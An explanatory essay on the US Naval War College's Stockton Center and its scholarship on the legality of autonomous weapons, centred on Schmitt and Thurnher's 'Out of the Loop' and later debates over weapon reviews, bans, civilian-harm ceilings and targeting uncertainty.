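# The Stockton Center for International Law and Its Scholarship on Autonomous Weapons

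## What is the Stockton Center, and who wrote its work on autonomous weapons?

The Stockton Center for International Law is the research department for international law and military operations at the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, where the Navy educates senior officers. Its lawyers, many of them in the military, study the rules that bind armed forces at sea, on land, in the air, in space and in computer networks. They also advise the fleet and publish the oldest international law periodical in the United States.

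The College's lawyers joined the public debate on autonomous weapons early. These weapons, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher (2013), two of the College's lawyers, replied at length in *Out of the Loop*. They argued that these weapons are not "unlawful per se", meaning that the law does not forbid them in all circumstances, and that armed forces could use some of them within the law of armed conflict, the international rules on how to fight a war. Colleagues at the Center have since written on the same questions and on AI in targeting more widely.

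### The Center and its journal

The College opened in 1884 with international law as one of the three subjects in its charter, according to the Center's journal, International Law Studies. Charles Stockton, the naval officer for whom the Center is named, lectured at the College on naval warfare in the 1890s. His lectures led to the journal's first volume, in 1895, and as president of the College he wrote the Navy's first legal code. The code's modern successor is the *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*, in which the Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard set out the law for their commanders. As the handbook's Primary Review Authority, the Center is responsible for maintaining the text.

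The U.S. Naval War College's *Stockton Center for International Law* page also lists original research, courses on the law of war and the law of the sea, legal support for wargames, and advice to the fleet and other parts of the Defense Department. Staff have also joined the expert groups that write manuals, which are unofficial restatements of the law in a particular field. The *Tallinn Manual* covers cyber operations, the San Remo and Newport manuals cover war at sea, and a Harvard manual covers air and missile warfare. No state has to follow a manual, but lawyers consult them when the treaties are old or lack detail.

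*International Law Studies* is peer-reviewed and free to read, and it covers more than weapons technology. The U.S. Naval War College's *Volume 108 (2026)* includes articles on deep seabed mining, the legality of nuclear weapons and Japan's civil defence at sea. The College's page on the Center lists James Crisfield as editor-in-chief, but the University of Reading's biography, *Professor James Kraska*, gives that title to Kraska, now the Center's chair. The Reiss Center on Law and Security's biography, *Michael Schmitt*, lists Schmitt as the journal's general editor emeritus.

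### Schmitt, Thurnher and Kraska

Schmitt spent 20 years as a judge advocate, or military lawyer, in the US Air Force. After retiring in 1999, he taught at the Marshall Center, a security studies institute in Germany, served as its dean, and then held a chair at Durham University in England. Chesney (2011), in *Mike Schmitt named as the new Chairman of the International Law Department*, relayed the College's announcement that Schmitt would take over the department on 1 October 2011. At the time, Schmitt was already directing the project that produced the *Tallinn Manual*. The first page of *Out of the Loop* gives the department's name, but later biographies describe Schmitt as a former chair of the Stockton Center.

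He had left the chair by 2019, when, according to the Strauss Center's *Michael Schmitt*, the College named him professor emeritus. He later returned as a distinguished scholar-in-residence. The University of Reading's *Michael Schmitt* now lists him as a professor there, with affiliations at New York University and Harvard. On 1 December, in *Law as "Friction"*, Schmitt and Jensen (2026) disagreed with assessments of war that treat legal compliance merely as a constraint.

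Thurnher was an Army lieutenant colonel and a military professor at the College when the article came out. He started as an intelligence officer in Germany and Kosovo, then trained as a lawyer. As an Army lawyer, he has advised a brigade in Afghanistan and worked for NATO in Germany. His most recent post on record is chief legal officer of the 82nd Airborne Division, with the rank of colonel, according to an undated Articles of War profile, *COL Jeffrey S. Thurnher*.

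James Kraska, a specialist in maritime law, was chair of the Center in June 2026. The National Interest's *James Kraska* lists him in another law professorship at the College from 2008 to 2013, so he overlapped with Schmitt. According to the U.S. Naval War College's *James Kraska, LL.M, S.J.D*, he studied the legal aspects of autonomous marine instruments at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution.

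*Out of the Loop* appeared in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, not in the Center's own journal. Its first page has a disclaimer that the views are the authors' alone and do not necessarily represent those of the Defense Department or any other government body. The article is therefore evidence of what two well-placed lawyers thought in 2013, not of the American government's position.

### Why the scholarship can matter, and which way it may lean

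Law journal articles aren't binding, but military lawyers' writing can still influence practice because the people who write the articles also teach officers, maintain reference books and return to advising units in the field. Thurnher's career is one example. Another is Lieutenant Colonel Durward Johnson, who advised forces deployed in Afghanistan and Iraq before he taught at the Center, according to Lawfare's *Durward Johnson*. The University of Reading's *Mike Schmitt has been appointed Professor of International Law at Reading* also describes Schmitt as a member of the US Secretary of State's advisory committee on international law.

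The U.S. Naval War College's *Stockton Center for International Law Hosts International Naval Warfare Workshop in Portugal* reports on a three-day course in Lisbon in May 2026 for about 140 officers, officials, academics and legal advisers from NATO and partner countries. The course used the *Newport Manual* as one of its principal references. This is good evidence that a text linked to the Center reaches people who advise commanders, though the manual concerns naval warfare and does not cover autonomous weapons.

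The *Commander's Handbook* may be the most important channel. The United States has not joined the main treaty on the conduct of attacks, so which of its rules bind American forces depends on customary law. Schmitt and Thurnher note that scholars and practitioners often treat the handbook as a strong indication of custom. The College thus maintains a text that other lawyers cite as evidence of the law. This is somewhat circular. For example, the article cites the *Tallinn Manual*, whose general editor was Schmitt, for the view that "some doubt" about a person's status is not enough to stop an attack. A group of experts wrote the manual, and the view may well be right, but the citation adds less independent support than it seems to.

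There is little evidence that *Out of the Loop* itself influenced governments. The Defense Department issued its directive on autonomy in weapons in November 2012, before the article was published, so the article cannot have shaped the directive. Other scholars have discussed the article. Lieutenant Colonel Christopher Ford's 2017 paper, *Autonomous Weapons and International Law*, presents the article's definition of autonomy alongside those of the American and British defence ministries and reaches a similar conclusion about the adequacy of existing law. But Ford did his research as a military professor at the Center and thanks Schmitt for his help, so his paper is weak evidence that the argument spread beyond the Center.

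Schmitt and Thurnher both worked for the Defense Department. They write openly that the United States and its allies have a substantial interest in "maintaining a technological edge", and that it would be irresponsible to pass up these weapons before anyone understands them. One would expect writers in that position to give heavy weight to the military disadvantages of a ban, and to read an open-ended standard, such as what a "reasonable" commander would do, with some sympathy for the commander. Official American doctrine sometimes leans this way. The *Commander's Handbook* counts objects that merely sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil exports, as lawful targets, which Schmitt and Thurnher acknowledge is controversial.

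None of that refutes their legal arguments. The same authors hold that existing law already forbids some conceivable autonomous weapons and would severely limit the use of others. Ford consulted Human Rights Watch as well as the Pentagon's research agency. Their employment is a reason to examine most closely their claims where the law leaves room for judgment, and their predictions about what the technology will be able to do.

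### The rules on attack

The law of armed conflict, which many lawyers call international humanitarian law, balances states' interest in fighting effectively against their interest in limiting the harm that fighting does. It has never guaranteed a fair fight, and an army may lawfully strike from beyond the enemy's range.

Its rules come partly from treaties, which bind the states that join them, and partly from customary law. A customary rule arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it, and it binds even states that have not joined a treaty containing it. The most important treaty on attacks is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States is not a party, but Schmitt and Thurnher consider most of its rules on attacks to be customary law as well, so they can use the treaty's wording when discussing American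 weapons.

Three of its rules carry most of the argument over autonomous weapons.

**Distinction** is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. The International Court of Justice has called it one of the law's "cardinal" principles. It is hard to apply because the status of people and objects can change. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. A building or vehicle becomes a military objective when it makes an effective contribution to military action and when destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage at that time. A bridge may therefore be a military objective one week but not the next.

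**Proportionality** forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that the test is the attacker's forecast, not the outcome. If a commander reasonably expects a strike to kill five civilians but unforeseeable events lead to fifteen deaths, the commander has not broken the rule as long as five deaths would not have been excessive. There is no agreed number or formula for "excessive". Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of an enemy command post. Destroying it early in a war brings a large advantage, while destroying it when the enemy is close to defeat brings much less. The same five expected deaths could be acceptable in the first case and excessive in the second.

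**Precautions in attack** are the steps an attacker must take beforehand to spare civilians. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. For example, if an air force can cut power to an enemy headquarters equally well by attacking transmission lines or a substation, and attacking the lines would endanger fewer civilians, it must attack the lines.

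An attack has to satisfy all three rules. A strike on an enemy tank satisfies distinction, but it breaks the rule of proportionality if the tank is beside a crowded hospital and matters little to the battle. A strike that causes modest civilian harm may still be unlawful if the attacker had another weapon available that would have worked as well, at no greater risk, and hurt fewer people.

### Three degrees of autonomy

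The word "autonomous" covers very different machines, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from people picturing different ones. Schmitt and Thurnher follow the Defense Department in classifying weapons by the role a human still has once the weapon is active.

With a semi-autonomous weapon, a human selects the target or category of targets and the weapon carries out the attack. The standard example is a "fire and forget" missile, which locks on to a target the pilot has identified and needs no further input from the pilot after launch. Such weapons were already common in 2013, and Human Rights Watch did not propose to ban them.

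A human-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can override it. The American examples are the Aegis combat system on warships and the Patriot system on land. Both defend against missiles that arrive with so little warning that a crew may not have time to approve every shot.

A fully autonomous weapon does the same with no supervising operator. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, the United States fielded no such lethal weapon in 2013, so their example is partly hypothetical. The Pentagon's research agency was then designing an unmanned vessel that could stay at sea for up to 90 days to find, track and attack submarines, with a human approving each attack, at least at first. The vessel would be fully autonomous if it needed no approval and nobody was watching who could intervene. The Defense Department's definition of an autonomous weapon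 system covers both supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. Ford points out that a crew can set Aegis to engage threats automatically or leave the decision to fire to an operator. Even in the second setting, the system picks the targets and supplies all the data the operator uses to decide. Ford wonders whether such a person adds anything or is "just pressing a button". A weapon's category can therefore depend on how its crew runs it, and a person's formal role in the sequence is a poor guide to how much judgment they exercise. Even a fully autonomous weapon depends on human decisions, since someone has to program limits on what it may attack and decide to send it into a particular area at a particular time, with whatever civilians happen to be there.

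## Are autonomous weapons unlawful in themselves, and should they be banned?

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity* in November 2012. *Losing Humanity* argued that fully autonomous weapons would be unable to tell soldiers from civilians, weigh civilian harm against military advantage, or judge a person's intentions. It also warned that robots would lack emotions such as compassion, which can lead soldiers to hold fire or refuse a dictator's order to shoot their own people. Human Rights Watch therefore asked states to ban the development, production and use of weapons that can choose to use lethal force without human input or supervision.

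Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, wrote that much of the Human Rights Watch report was wrong about either the facts or the law. The *Harvard National Security Journal* posted this reply on 5 February, and he and Thurnher expanded it into *Out of the Loop* that spring. Schmitt found the call for a ban odd because, if no autonomous weapon could meet the standards that Human Rights Watch cited, customary law would already forbid all of them without a new treaty.

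### One lawful use is enough

Schmitt and Thurnher argue that the critics fail to separate whether the law forbids a weapon outright from whether it forbids a particular use of the weapon. Biological weapons are unlawful per se, so a state may not use them even against enemy troops. A rifle is lawful, although shooting a prisoner with it is a crime. Most of Human Rights Watch's objections concern use. Many attacks with a weapon that cannot weigh proportionality might be unlawful, but that would not make the weapon unlawful per se.

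This answer is not quite complete. If an autonomous weapon could not comply with the rules on attack in any circumstances, the two questions would have the same answer. Schmitt and Thurnher therefore need to identify at least one lawful use, and they look for it under three tests.

**Unnecessary suffering.** Since 1899 treaties have forbidden weapons that cause combatants suffering with no military purpose. Autonomy makes no difference to this test, which concerns only what a weapon does to the person it hits. An autonomous vehicle could still carry an unlawful bomb, such as one with fragments that surgeons would struggle to find, and the combination would be unlawful in itself. *Losing Humanity* does not mention this test.

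Most of the dispute is about the rule against weapons that an attacker cannot direct at a specific military target. Schmitt and Thurnher compare autonomous weapons with the SCUD missiles that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. The SCUD was a lawful weapon, but Iraq used it unlawfully by firing it at cities, where it was too inaccurate to hit the military targets they contained. Iraq could lawfully fire the missiles at troops in open desert, and some hit very large bases without seriously endangering civilians.

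An autonomous weapon that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier is not unlawful per se, because a commander could still use it lawfully where no civilians are present. For example, a commander could send it against a tank formation in a remote desert, or launch it from a warship on the high seas far from shipping routes. Using the same weapon on a road with both military and civilian traffic would be unlawful.

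As a reply to the claim that all such weapons are unlawful, I think most lawyers would accept this, and

Anderson, Reisner and Waxman reach the same result on all three tests in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014). Anderson and Waxman are American law professors, and Reisner once headed the Israeli military's international law department.

The desert case is harder than Schmitt and Thurnher allow. Soldiers in deserts and at sea may surrender or be too badly wounded to fight, and the law protects them as well as civilians. A machine that cannot recognise a civilian may not recognise a surrender either. Schmitt and Thurnher discuss surrender only in answer to a different objection, noting that the law already forbids attacking such people. That rule governs how weapons are used, so their conclusion still holds.

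They also qualify the test. A weapon fails it if there are no circumstances, "given its intended use", in which it can discriminate. If a manufacturer designs an anti-personnel system for cities, the system must be able to distinguish civilians from combatants, or it is unlawful per se, even if someone could use it in a desert instead. One of their footnotes adds that many of the bombs dropped from high altitude in the Second World War would count as indiscriminate today, because accuracy has improved. Those bombs could also have hit troops in a desert, so the footnote is consistent with the SCUD example only if the test depends on intended use, judged by the standards of the time. On that reading, the desert case shows that weapons meant for deserts pass the test, but it is little guide to weapons meant for other places.

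Schmitt and Thurnher also dispute the factual premise. Modern sensors can measure an object's shape and speed, identify its engine and materials, and intercept its communications. People, meanwhile, make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots flew past two American helicopters, took them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. These cases show that a human decision doesn't guarantee accuracy, but not how often a machine would make the same mistake or a worse one.

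A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody can control its effects. The standard example is a contagious disease, which keeps spreading after its release. Malware may also fail this test if its design makes it likely to spread into civilian networks and cause injury or physical damage there. Some critics might call an autonomous weapon uncontrollable because nobody can predict all its decisions. Anderson and colleagues reply that the rule concerns a weapon's effects, not its decisions. That distinction is less clear for an autonomous weapon than for a bomb, because the autonomous weapon's choice of target determines who suffers the effects.

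Schmitt and Thurnher argue that a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets needs geographical limits, even if it passes all three tests. Its range or programming must keep it out of areas where there are civilians. They add that it must "arguably" have a time limit too, since few places stay free of civilians forever. In February, Schmitt had described time limits only as something designers could add.

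### What a legal review can catch

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". This review is the main procedure for identifying an unlawful weapon before it reaches a battlefield.

Schmitt and Thurnher argue that the review should judge only a weapon's intended use, not every possible misuse. Proportionality and precautions fall largely outside it because they depend on the circumstances of each attack. The exception is a weapon for one predictable operation, such as malware written for a particular attack. Schmitt and Thurnher agree with Human Rights Watch that reviews should start early and that any significant modification requires a new one, but they doubt that reviews will restrict autonomous weapons as a class.

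The obvious objection to a narrow review is that it misses what people fear about these weapons, which is how they will behave around civilians. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) partly answers this objection. Buchan, a colleague of Schmitt's at Reading, agrees that reviewers should judge normal use and that commanders usually decide questions of proportionality. But he wants reviewers to ask whether a weapon makes compliance harder and, if so, to attach conditions. His example is an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun. In tests it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can turn those results into a checklist for commanders.

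AI makes test results harder to trust. Developers cannot always explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so a weapon may pass its tests more by luck than by sound design. Training data may be biased or omit conditions that the weapon will meet in war. A system that continues to learn may behave in ways that nobody tested. An enemy may also deceive a system, for instance by altering a school bus so that the system classifies it as a military vehicle. Buchan would require technical experts to satisfy reviewers on these points. If they cannot, in his view, reviewers should impose strict conditions, such as defensive use only or constant human control, and reject the weapon if those are not enough. Schmitt and Thurnher considered the difficulties similar to those of reviewing any complicated modern weapon, a view that was more plausible when a weapon's behaviour came mostly from rules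 that someone had written.

Buchan says a state must review a weapon again after a material change to the weapon or to the state's legal obligations, but that Article 36 does not require the continuous review Australia plans for autonomous systems. This is a weakness in his version, because a system that learns in service can change without anyone modifying it, and it is unclear who would notice when the change became material.

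More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 are known to review new weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher hold that customary law obliges even non-members to review a new weapon before using it. The United States has since stated that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law, and it conducts its reviews as a matter of policy. Governments usually keep the results secret, so outsiders have little way to judge how rigorous the reviews are.

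### The Martens Clause

Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross want reviewers to apply a further standard, the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899. Its modern form keeps people under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. If the clause imposes a duty of its own, it could severely restrict autonomous weapons, since many people find it repugnant for a machine to decide to kill.

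Schmitt and Thurnher read the clause as a fallback for gaps in the law. They argue that treaties and custom now cover weapons so thoroughly that a weapon is very unlikely to violate only the clause. Critics can answer that having many rules does not mean that any of them covers this case. The treaties that Schmitt and Thurnher list here deal with incendiary weapons, air-dropped mines and cluster munitions, not with letting a machine decide to kill.

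Buchan disagrees with both sides and treats the clause as an aid to interpreting the other rules. He finds that state practice does not support a free-standing duty to obey humanity and public conscience, but he also rejects the idea that the clause fills gaps in the law. On his view, the clause could not ban autonomous weapons by itself. It could still matter where a treaty applies, for example when a reviewer has to choose between a strict and a loose reading of "feasible" precautions.

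### Ban the weapons or adapt the law?

States can ban weapons that are not already unlawful, because a ban would create new law. Many states have banned anti-personnel landmines, which also have some lawful uses. The argument over whether autonomous weapons are unlawful in themselves therefore does not settle whether they should be banned.

Supporters of a ban combine doubts about the technology with a moral claim that a person should make the decision to kill. Some also argue that states should not field weapons whose risks they do not understand. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, proposed a moratorium until states agreed on a legal framework. Others asked for at least "meaningful human control", which became a major theme when states met in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of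 arms.

Schmitt and Thurnher reply that a ban would be premature and could lead to more civilian deaths. If a treaty banned an autonomous weapon that could destroy a target with less civilian harm than any weapon under human control, a commander could still lawfully use a more harmful weapon, provided that the harm was not excessive, and more civilians would die. The reasoning is valid, but it depends on autonomous weapons sometimes being the less harmful choice. Schmitt admitted in February that nobody could yet confirm this or rule it out. The same uncertainty supports the case for caution. The two sides disagree about whether it is worse to risk giving up a weapon that might have spared civilians or to risk waiting until armies depend on one that does not.

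Anderson and colleagues also argue that a ban would be easy to evade. An autonomous weapon and a highly automated one with a human override use nearly the same technology, and an engineer could probably remove the override by reprogramming the system. To tell the two apart, an inspector would have to know how the crew operates the weapon. They add that a ban would give an advantage to states that cheated or refused to join.

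Anderson and colleagues propose adapting existing law at three levels. States would eventually adopt an international instrument confirming that the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons. It could also specify what a commander must know before deploying one and set design standards, such as a kill switch or minimum sensor quality. Governments would publish national policies, while armed forces and manufacturers would work out testing and operating procedures. The group prefers informal discussion to early treaty negotiations because it expects such negotiations to lock governments into rigid positions. A document like the *Tallinn Manual*, but with more direct participation by states, might work.

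The plan is more flexible than a ban, but it has the same enforcement problem. If outsiders cannot tell whether a weapon has a working override, they cannot easily verify a design standard that requires one. The proposal also assumes an answer to the moral question of whether a machine may decide to kill. Anderson and colleagues want rules to favour whichever causes less harm, human or machine. People who believe that only a person may decide to kill would reject that standard even if machines had a better record.

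### The 2013 forecasts in 2026

Schmitt and Thurnher called a ban premature partly because no such weapons had "even left the drawing board". That was doubtful even in 2013. The Pentagon definition they use includes human-supervised systems, and two of these, Aegis and Patriot, had been in service for years. Unsupervised weapons existed too. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, is a drone that circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it without an operator's approval. Buchan now treats Israel's Iron Dome as an autonomous weapon system that can make the final decision to intercept a rocket, whereas Schmitt and Thurnher classed it as human-supervised. But the Harpy attacks radars and Iron Dome attacks rockets, so neither shows that a machine can tell civilians from fighters in a city.

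Schmitt and Thurnher base their claim that robots will not "go rogue" on an interview with a researcher at the Naval Research Laboratory. They accept that weapons will malfunction and that hackers may seize them, but they dismiss the idea of machines "taking on a life of their own" as a Hollywood invention. If they mean only that machines will not rebel, nothing in Buchan's article contradicts them. If they also mean that machines will not behave in ways no one programmed or foresaw, the claim has held up poorly, since Buchan treats such behaviour as an ordinary problem for legal review. This broader claim was also hard to reconcile with their own prediction that future weapons would learn from their surroundings and show human-like cognitive abilities.

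American policy has changed less than Schmitt and Thurnher expected. Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, never banned autonomous weapons. It allowed human-supervised systems to defend bases and crewed vehicles, as long as they did not select people as targets. Most other lethal autonomous weapons needed approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Schmitt and Thurnher predicted that these restrictions would evolve "in lock step" with the technology. They also thought the United States would probably stop keeping a human in the loop, because remote operation takes many people, an enemy can jam the link, and humans may be too slow. When the Department reissued the directive in January 2023, it kept both the senior review and the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

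Schmitt and Thurnher's forecast about a treaty was half right. They thought it improbable that any state would seriously consider a ban until the weapons were better understood, but Pakistan called for one in May 2013, the month their article appeared. They also called an international consensus for a ban "highly implausible", and that prediction has held up better. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, but when Buchan published in 2026, states were still considering whether they needed a new treaty. Schmitt and Thurnher knew of only one modern case in which states had banned a weapon before anyone fielded it, the 1995 ban on lasers that blind permanently. States gave up little by agreeing to it, because lasers that blind temporarily can generally do the same military job.

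## Can a weapon comply with the law if it cannot make legal judgments itself?

A commander can break the law with a lawful weapon, so the second half of *Out of the Loop* deals with how armed forces would use autonomous weapons. Like their critics, Schmitt and Thurnher doubt that machines will soon be able to judge the military value of an attack or when civilian harm becomes excessive. But they argue that people can make these judgments before launch and give the weapon limits that it can measure.

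### A ceiling on civilian harm

Proportionality requires an attacker to compare the expected civilian harm with the expected military advantage. Schmitt and Thurnher think software can estimate the harm. American forces already forecast civilian casualties with a procedure called the collateral damage estimate methodology. Its inputs include the weapon's precision and blast, the attacker's tactics, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside. The result determines how senior an officer must approve the strike. That officer still has to weigh the expected casualties against the expected advantage.

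The claim about the first forecast is a little hasty. For a planned strike, analysts can watch one building for days. A weapon that finds its own target has to estimate how many civilians are near a spot that nobody chose in advance, and that estimate could be wrong even if the weapon's later calculations are correct.

Military advantage is harder to judge because it depends on the rest of the war. Destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops is worth more than destroying the same tank far from the front. Schmitt and Thurnher propose that a person decide in advance the highest number of expected civilian deaths to accept for each type of target, and they suggest a limit of one death for a tank in heavy fighting.

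With that setting, the weapon could attack a tank only if it estimated that at most one civilian would die. On some systems an operator could change the ceiling before launch or by remote link during the mission. Later systems might change it themselves, within rules written by people, such as raising it for a concentration of tanks, which is more dangerous than a single tank, or for a tank heading towards the front. If destroying a tank would not justify even one death, and nobody can adjust the ceiling, the commander must not use the weapon.

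The ceiling applies to expected deaths because the legality of an attack depends on the forecast. If one death was acceptable, a commander whose weapon forecast one and killed three people has not broken the rule, provided it was reasonable to rely on the forecast. A commander who knew that the system often failed to detect people indoors could not use its forecast as an excuse.

Human Rights Watch objected that proportionality requires more than "a balancing of quantitative data" and that nobody could program a robot to duplicate the human psychology involved. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that the law does not require perfection from people either. The Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I allows commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgment", so the ceiling on collateral damage only has to be reasonable.

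How well a fixed ceiling on expected deaths answers the objection depends on the mission. At any moment, destroying a given tank would justify at most a certain number of expected deaths, even if reasonable commanders would disagree about the figure. A ceiling is safe if it never exceeds that number for any tank the weapon may meet before someone can change the setting. A ceiling of one will usually meet this test on a short mission against an advancing armoured force, though the weapon will forgo some lawful attacks. It fails if a tank's military value drops sharply during the mission, for instance because the crew has abandoned it, and the weapon cannot detect the change. The objection is therefore stronger when the ceiling is higher and the mission longer.

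The tank example also leaves out part of the proportionality rule, which covers injuries and damage to civilian property as well as deaths. A programmer would therefore need a common scale for a death, a lost leg and a ruined house. A ceiling for each tank also does not limit the total. A weapon that destroys ten tanks, with one expected civilian death each time, may kill ten civilians under a setting that someone chose with a single tank in mind. Schmitt and Thurnher tell the commander to consider all the attacks that will follow, but do not explain how to add them up.

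Numbers of this kind may also change how people think. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, warns that relying too much on computer models could displace judgment about context and make civilian harm seem normal. Her article is about software that advises people, who can at least question a figure before acting on it. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, expects AI to make the vaguer parts of the targeting rules more mechanical. If he is right, armies could come to define "excessive" by a ceiling that was first meant as a cautious substitute for it.

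### Doubt about the target

An attacker who is in doubt about whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Some doubt nearly always remains, so Schmitt and Thurnher ask whether it would make a reasonable attacker hesitate in the same circumstances. By their standard, an autonomous weapon should not attack if a reasonable person would not attack given all the information the weapon has from its sensors and other sources.

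Engineers would have to turn this test into numbers. A small body suggests a child and lowers the probability that the target is lawful, while carrying a rifle or launching a missile raises it. Someone would then set the level of doubt at which the weapon must hold its fire. That level could be higher on an active battlefield than in a quiet area. Schmitt and Thurnher see one advantage over soldiers, which is that a machine has no life to protect, so its programmers can make it wait until someone shoots at it, which removes much of the doubt.

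A hypothetical drone illustrates why the setting has to suit the place. Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, described it in the Lieber Institute's *Future of Warfare and Law Series* (2025). The drone recognises 99 percent of the armoured vehicles it detects but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. If it meets 100 armoured vehicles and 10 buses, it will attack about 99 of the vehicles and one bus. If it meets 10 armoured vehicles and 100 buses, it will attack about 10 of each. Its error rates are the same in both places, but in the second, about half of its strikes hit buses.

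Trumbull suggests flying the drone at night, when the buses are empty, and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools, where the buses usually park. A smaller warhead would protect people near a real target in a city. A person can make all of these decisions before launch, which supports Schmitt and Thurnher's argument. These precautions do more to prevent deaths than to prevent mistaken strikes, though, since an empty bus parked elsewhere is still a civilian object.

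Schmitt himself later questioned the use of thresholds. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), Schmitt and Schauss, both then at the Center, argued that attackers do not and should not treat "certain enough" as one particular level. How sure an attacker must be depends on the whole situation. They used formulas to show how the factors interact, but warned that using the formulas to calculate decisions would "badly distort our intent". The 2013 proposal partly accommodates this view, because it lets thresholds vary with the setting. But the weapon Schmitt and Thurnher describe needs a numerical threshold when it fires, and Schmitt and Schauss decline to say what that number should be.

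In *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), a volume of the Center's journal, International Law Studies, the international lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem examines battlefield uncertainty under the law of armed conflict and human rights law. She finds obligations to reduce uncertainty and to refrain from attacking when too much remains. *Out of the Loop* covers both obligations in its discussion of precautions and doubt. Van Benthem also considers the new uncertainties that AI can introduce, which are a problem for a weapon that relies on its own confidence scores. A score may show how closely an object matches what the system learned to recognise as a tank, but not whether the system learned the wrong thing. Only outside testing can reveal that, and the commander needs to know the result before choosing a threshold.

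### The duty to choose the less harmful weapon

Schmitt and Thurnher say the key to the whole controversy is one precaution, the duty to choose the least harmful means that will work. Suppose that an autonomous weapon would probably kill three civilians, a remotely piloted aircraft would probably kill one, and neither number is excessive. If the aircraft is available, is just as likely to succeed and poses no great risk to its operator, using the autonomous weapon is illegal.

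Trabucco and Heller point out in *Beyond the Ban* that the duty can also require states to use autonomous weapons they own, in situations where the weapons come to comply with the law better than soldiers do.

Precautions also govern how a commander uses the weapon. If it has sensors that can tell military aircraft from civilian ones, the commander may not send it out with those sensors off where airliners might be flying. The commander may also have to send a drone ahead to find the enemy, so that the weapon searches a smaller area and is less likely to mistake civilians for fighters. But this isn't required if the drone would run a serious risk for little benefit, or if it is needed more for another operation.

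Schmitt and Thurnher think this duty should greatly reassure those who want a ban, though they admit it has "a fair degree of elasticity". That elasticity matters more than they suggest, because armed forces want autonomous weapons mainly for situations in which a human-controlled weapon would be too slow, lose its radio link or put a crew in danger. The alternative is often not feasible in those situations, so the duty restricts autonomous weapons least there. A commander also needs to know how much harm each weapon would cause, but Trabucco and Heller found no systematic comparison of machines and soldiers.

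### Deciding before launch

Schmitt and Thurnher argue that people still make the subjective decisions the law requires, but make them earlier. They are answering critics who had argued that autonomous weapons cannot comply with the law because they cannot make such decisions. Programmers or operators first turn judgments about harm and doubt into settings. A commander then decides whether to send the weapon into a particular battle, and must understand these settings as well as the weapon's range and blast radius. During the mission, the weapon compares its measurements with the settings, and breaks off or requests guidance if an attack would exceed them. Schmitt and Thurnher compare the settings to rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when they may fire and that are often stricter than the law. Because people set these limits in advance, they find it somewhat misleading to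 describe humans as "out of the loop".

They add the qualification that people controlling a weapon can sometimes reconsider an attack until the moment of impact, whereas with an autonomous weapon the last chance may come at launch, especially underwater or where the enemy is jamming communications. The longer the weapon operates after that, the more likely it is to do something the commander did not foresee, and the less reasonable the decision to use it becomes. For example, programmers may have relied on a study of when people move through a district, and those habits may have changed since.

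Schmitt and Thurnher give no maximum time, and a single limit would make little sense. The Pentagon's submarine-hunting vessel might endanger few civilians underwater in mid-ocean, even on an unsupervised 90-day mission. Trumbull considers a weapon that hunts tanks for 24 hours over 100 square miles. It might find one in an open field or on a city street, and the commander does not know which at launch. Even one day may be too long for this weapon, unless it can distinguish between the two settings and is programmed not to fire in the city.

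The legal scholar Markus Wagner, whom Schmitt and Thurnher quote, concluded in 2012 that armies could use such weapons only "in the rarest of circumstances", which would "render them useless". Schmitt and Thurnher reject this, but their own conditions bring their position closer to his. A weapon with a low ceiling, a short mission and a restricted area can do much less than the word "autonomous" suggests. "Useless" was still too strong, since a weapon that attacks only a narrow class of objects, such as Israel's radar-attacking Harpy, can be valuable to an army.

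### Are human soldiers the right standard?

Schmitt and Thurnher repeatedly say that the law may not hold a machine to a higher standard than a person. Their examples are the Vincennes, whose crew misread correct data and shot down an airliner, and the American helicopters shot down in 1994. The Vincennes crew's mistake is a good argument for giving people better instruments, but it does not show that a computer in charge would have recognised the airliner and held its fire.

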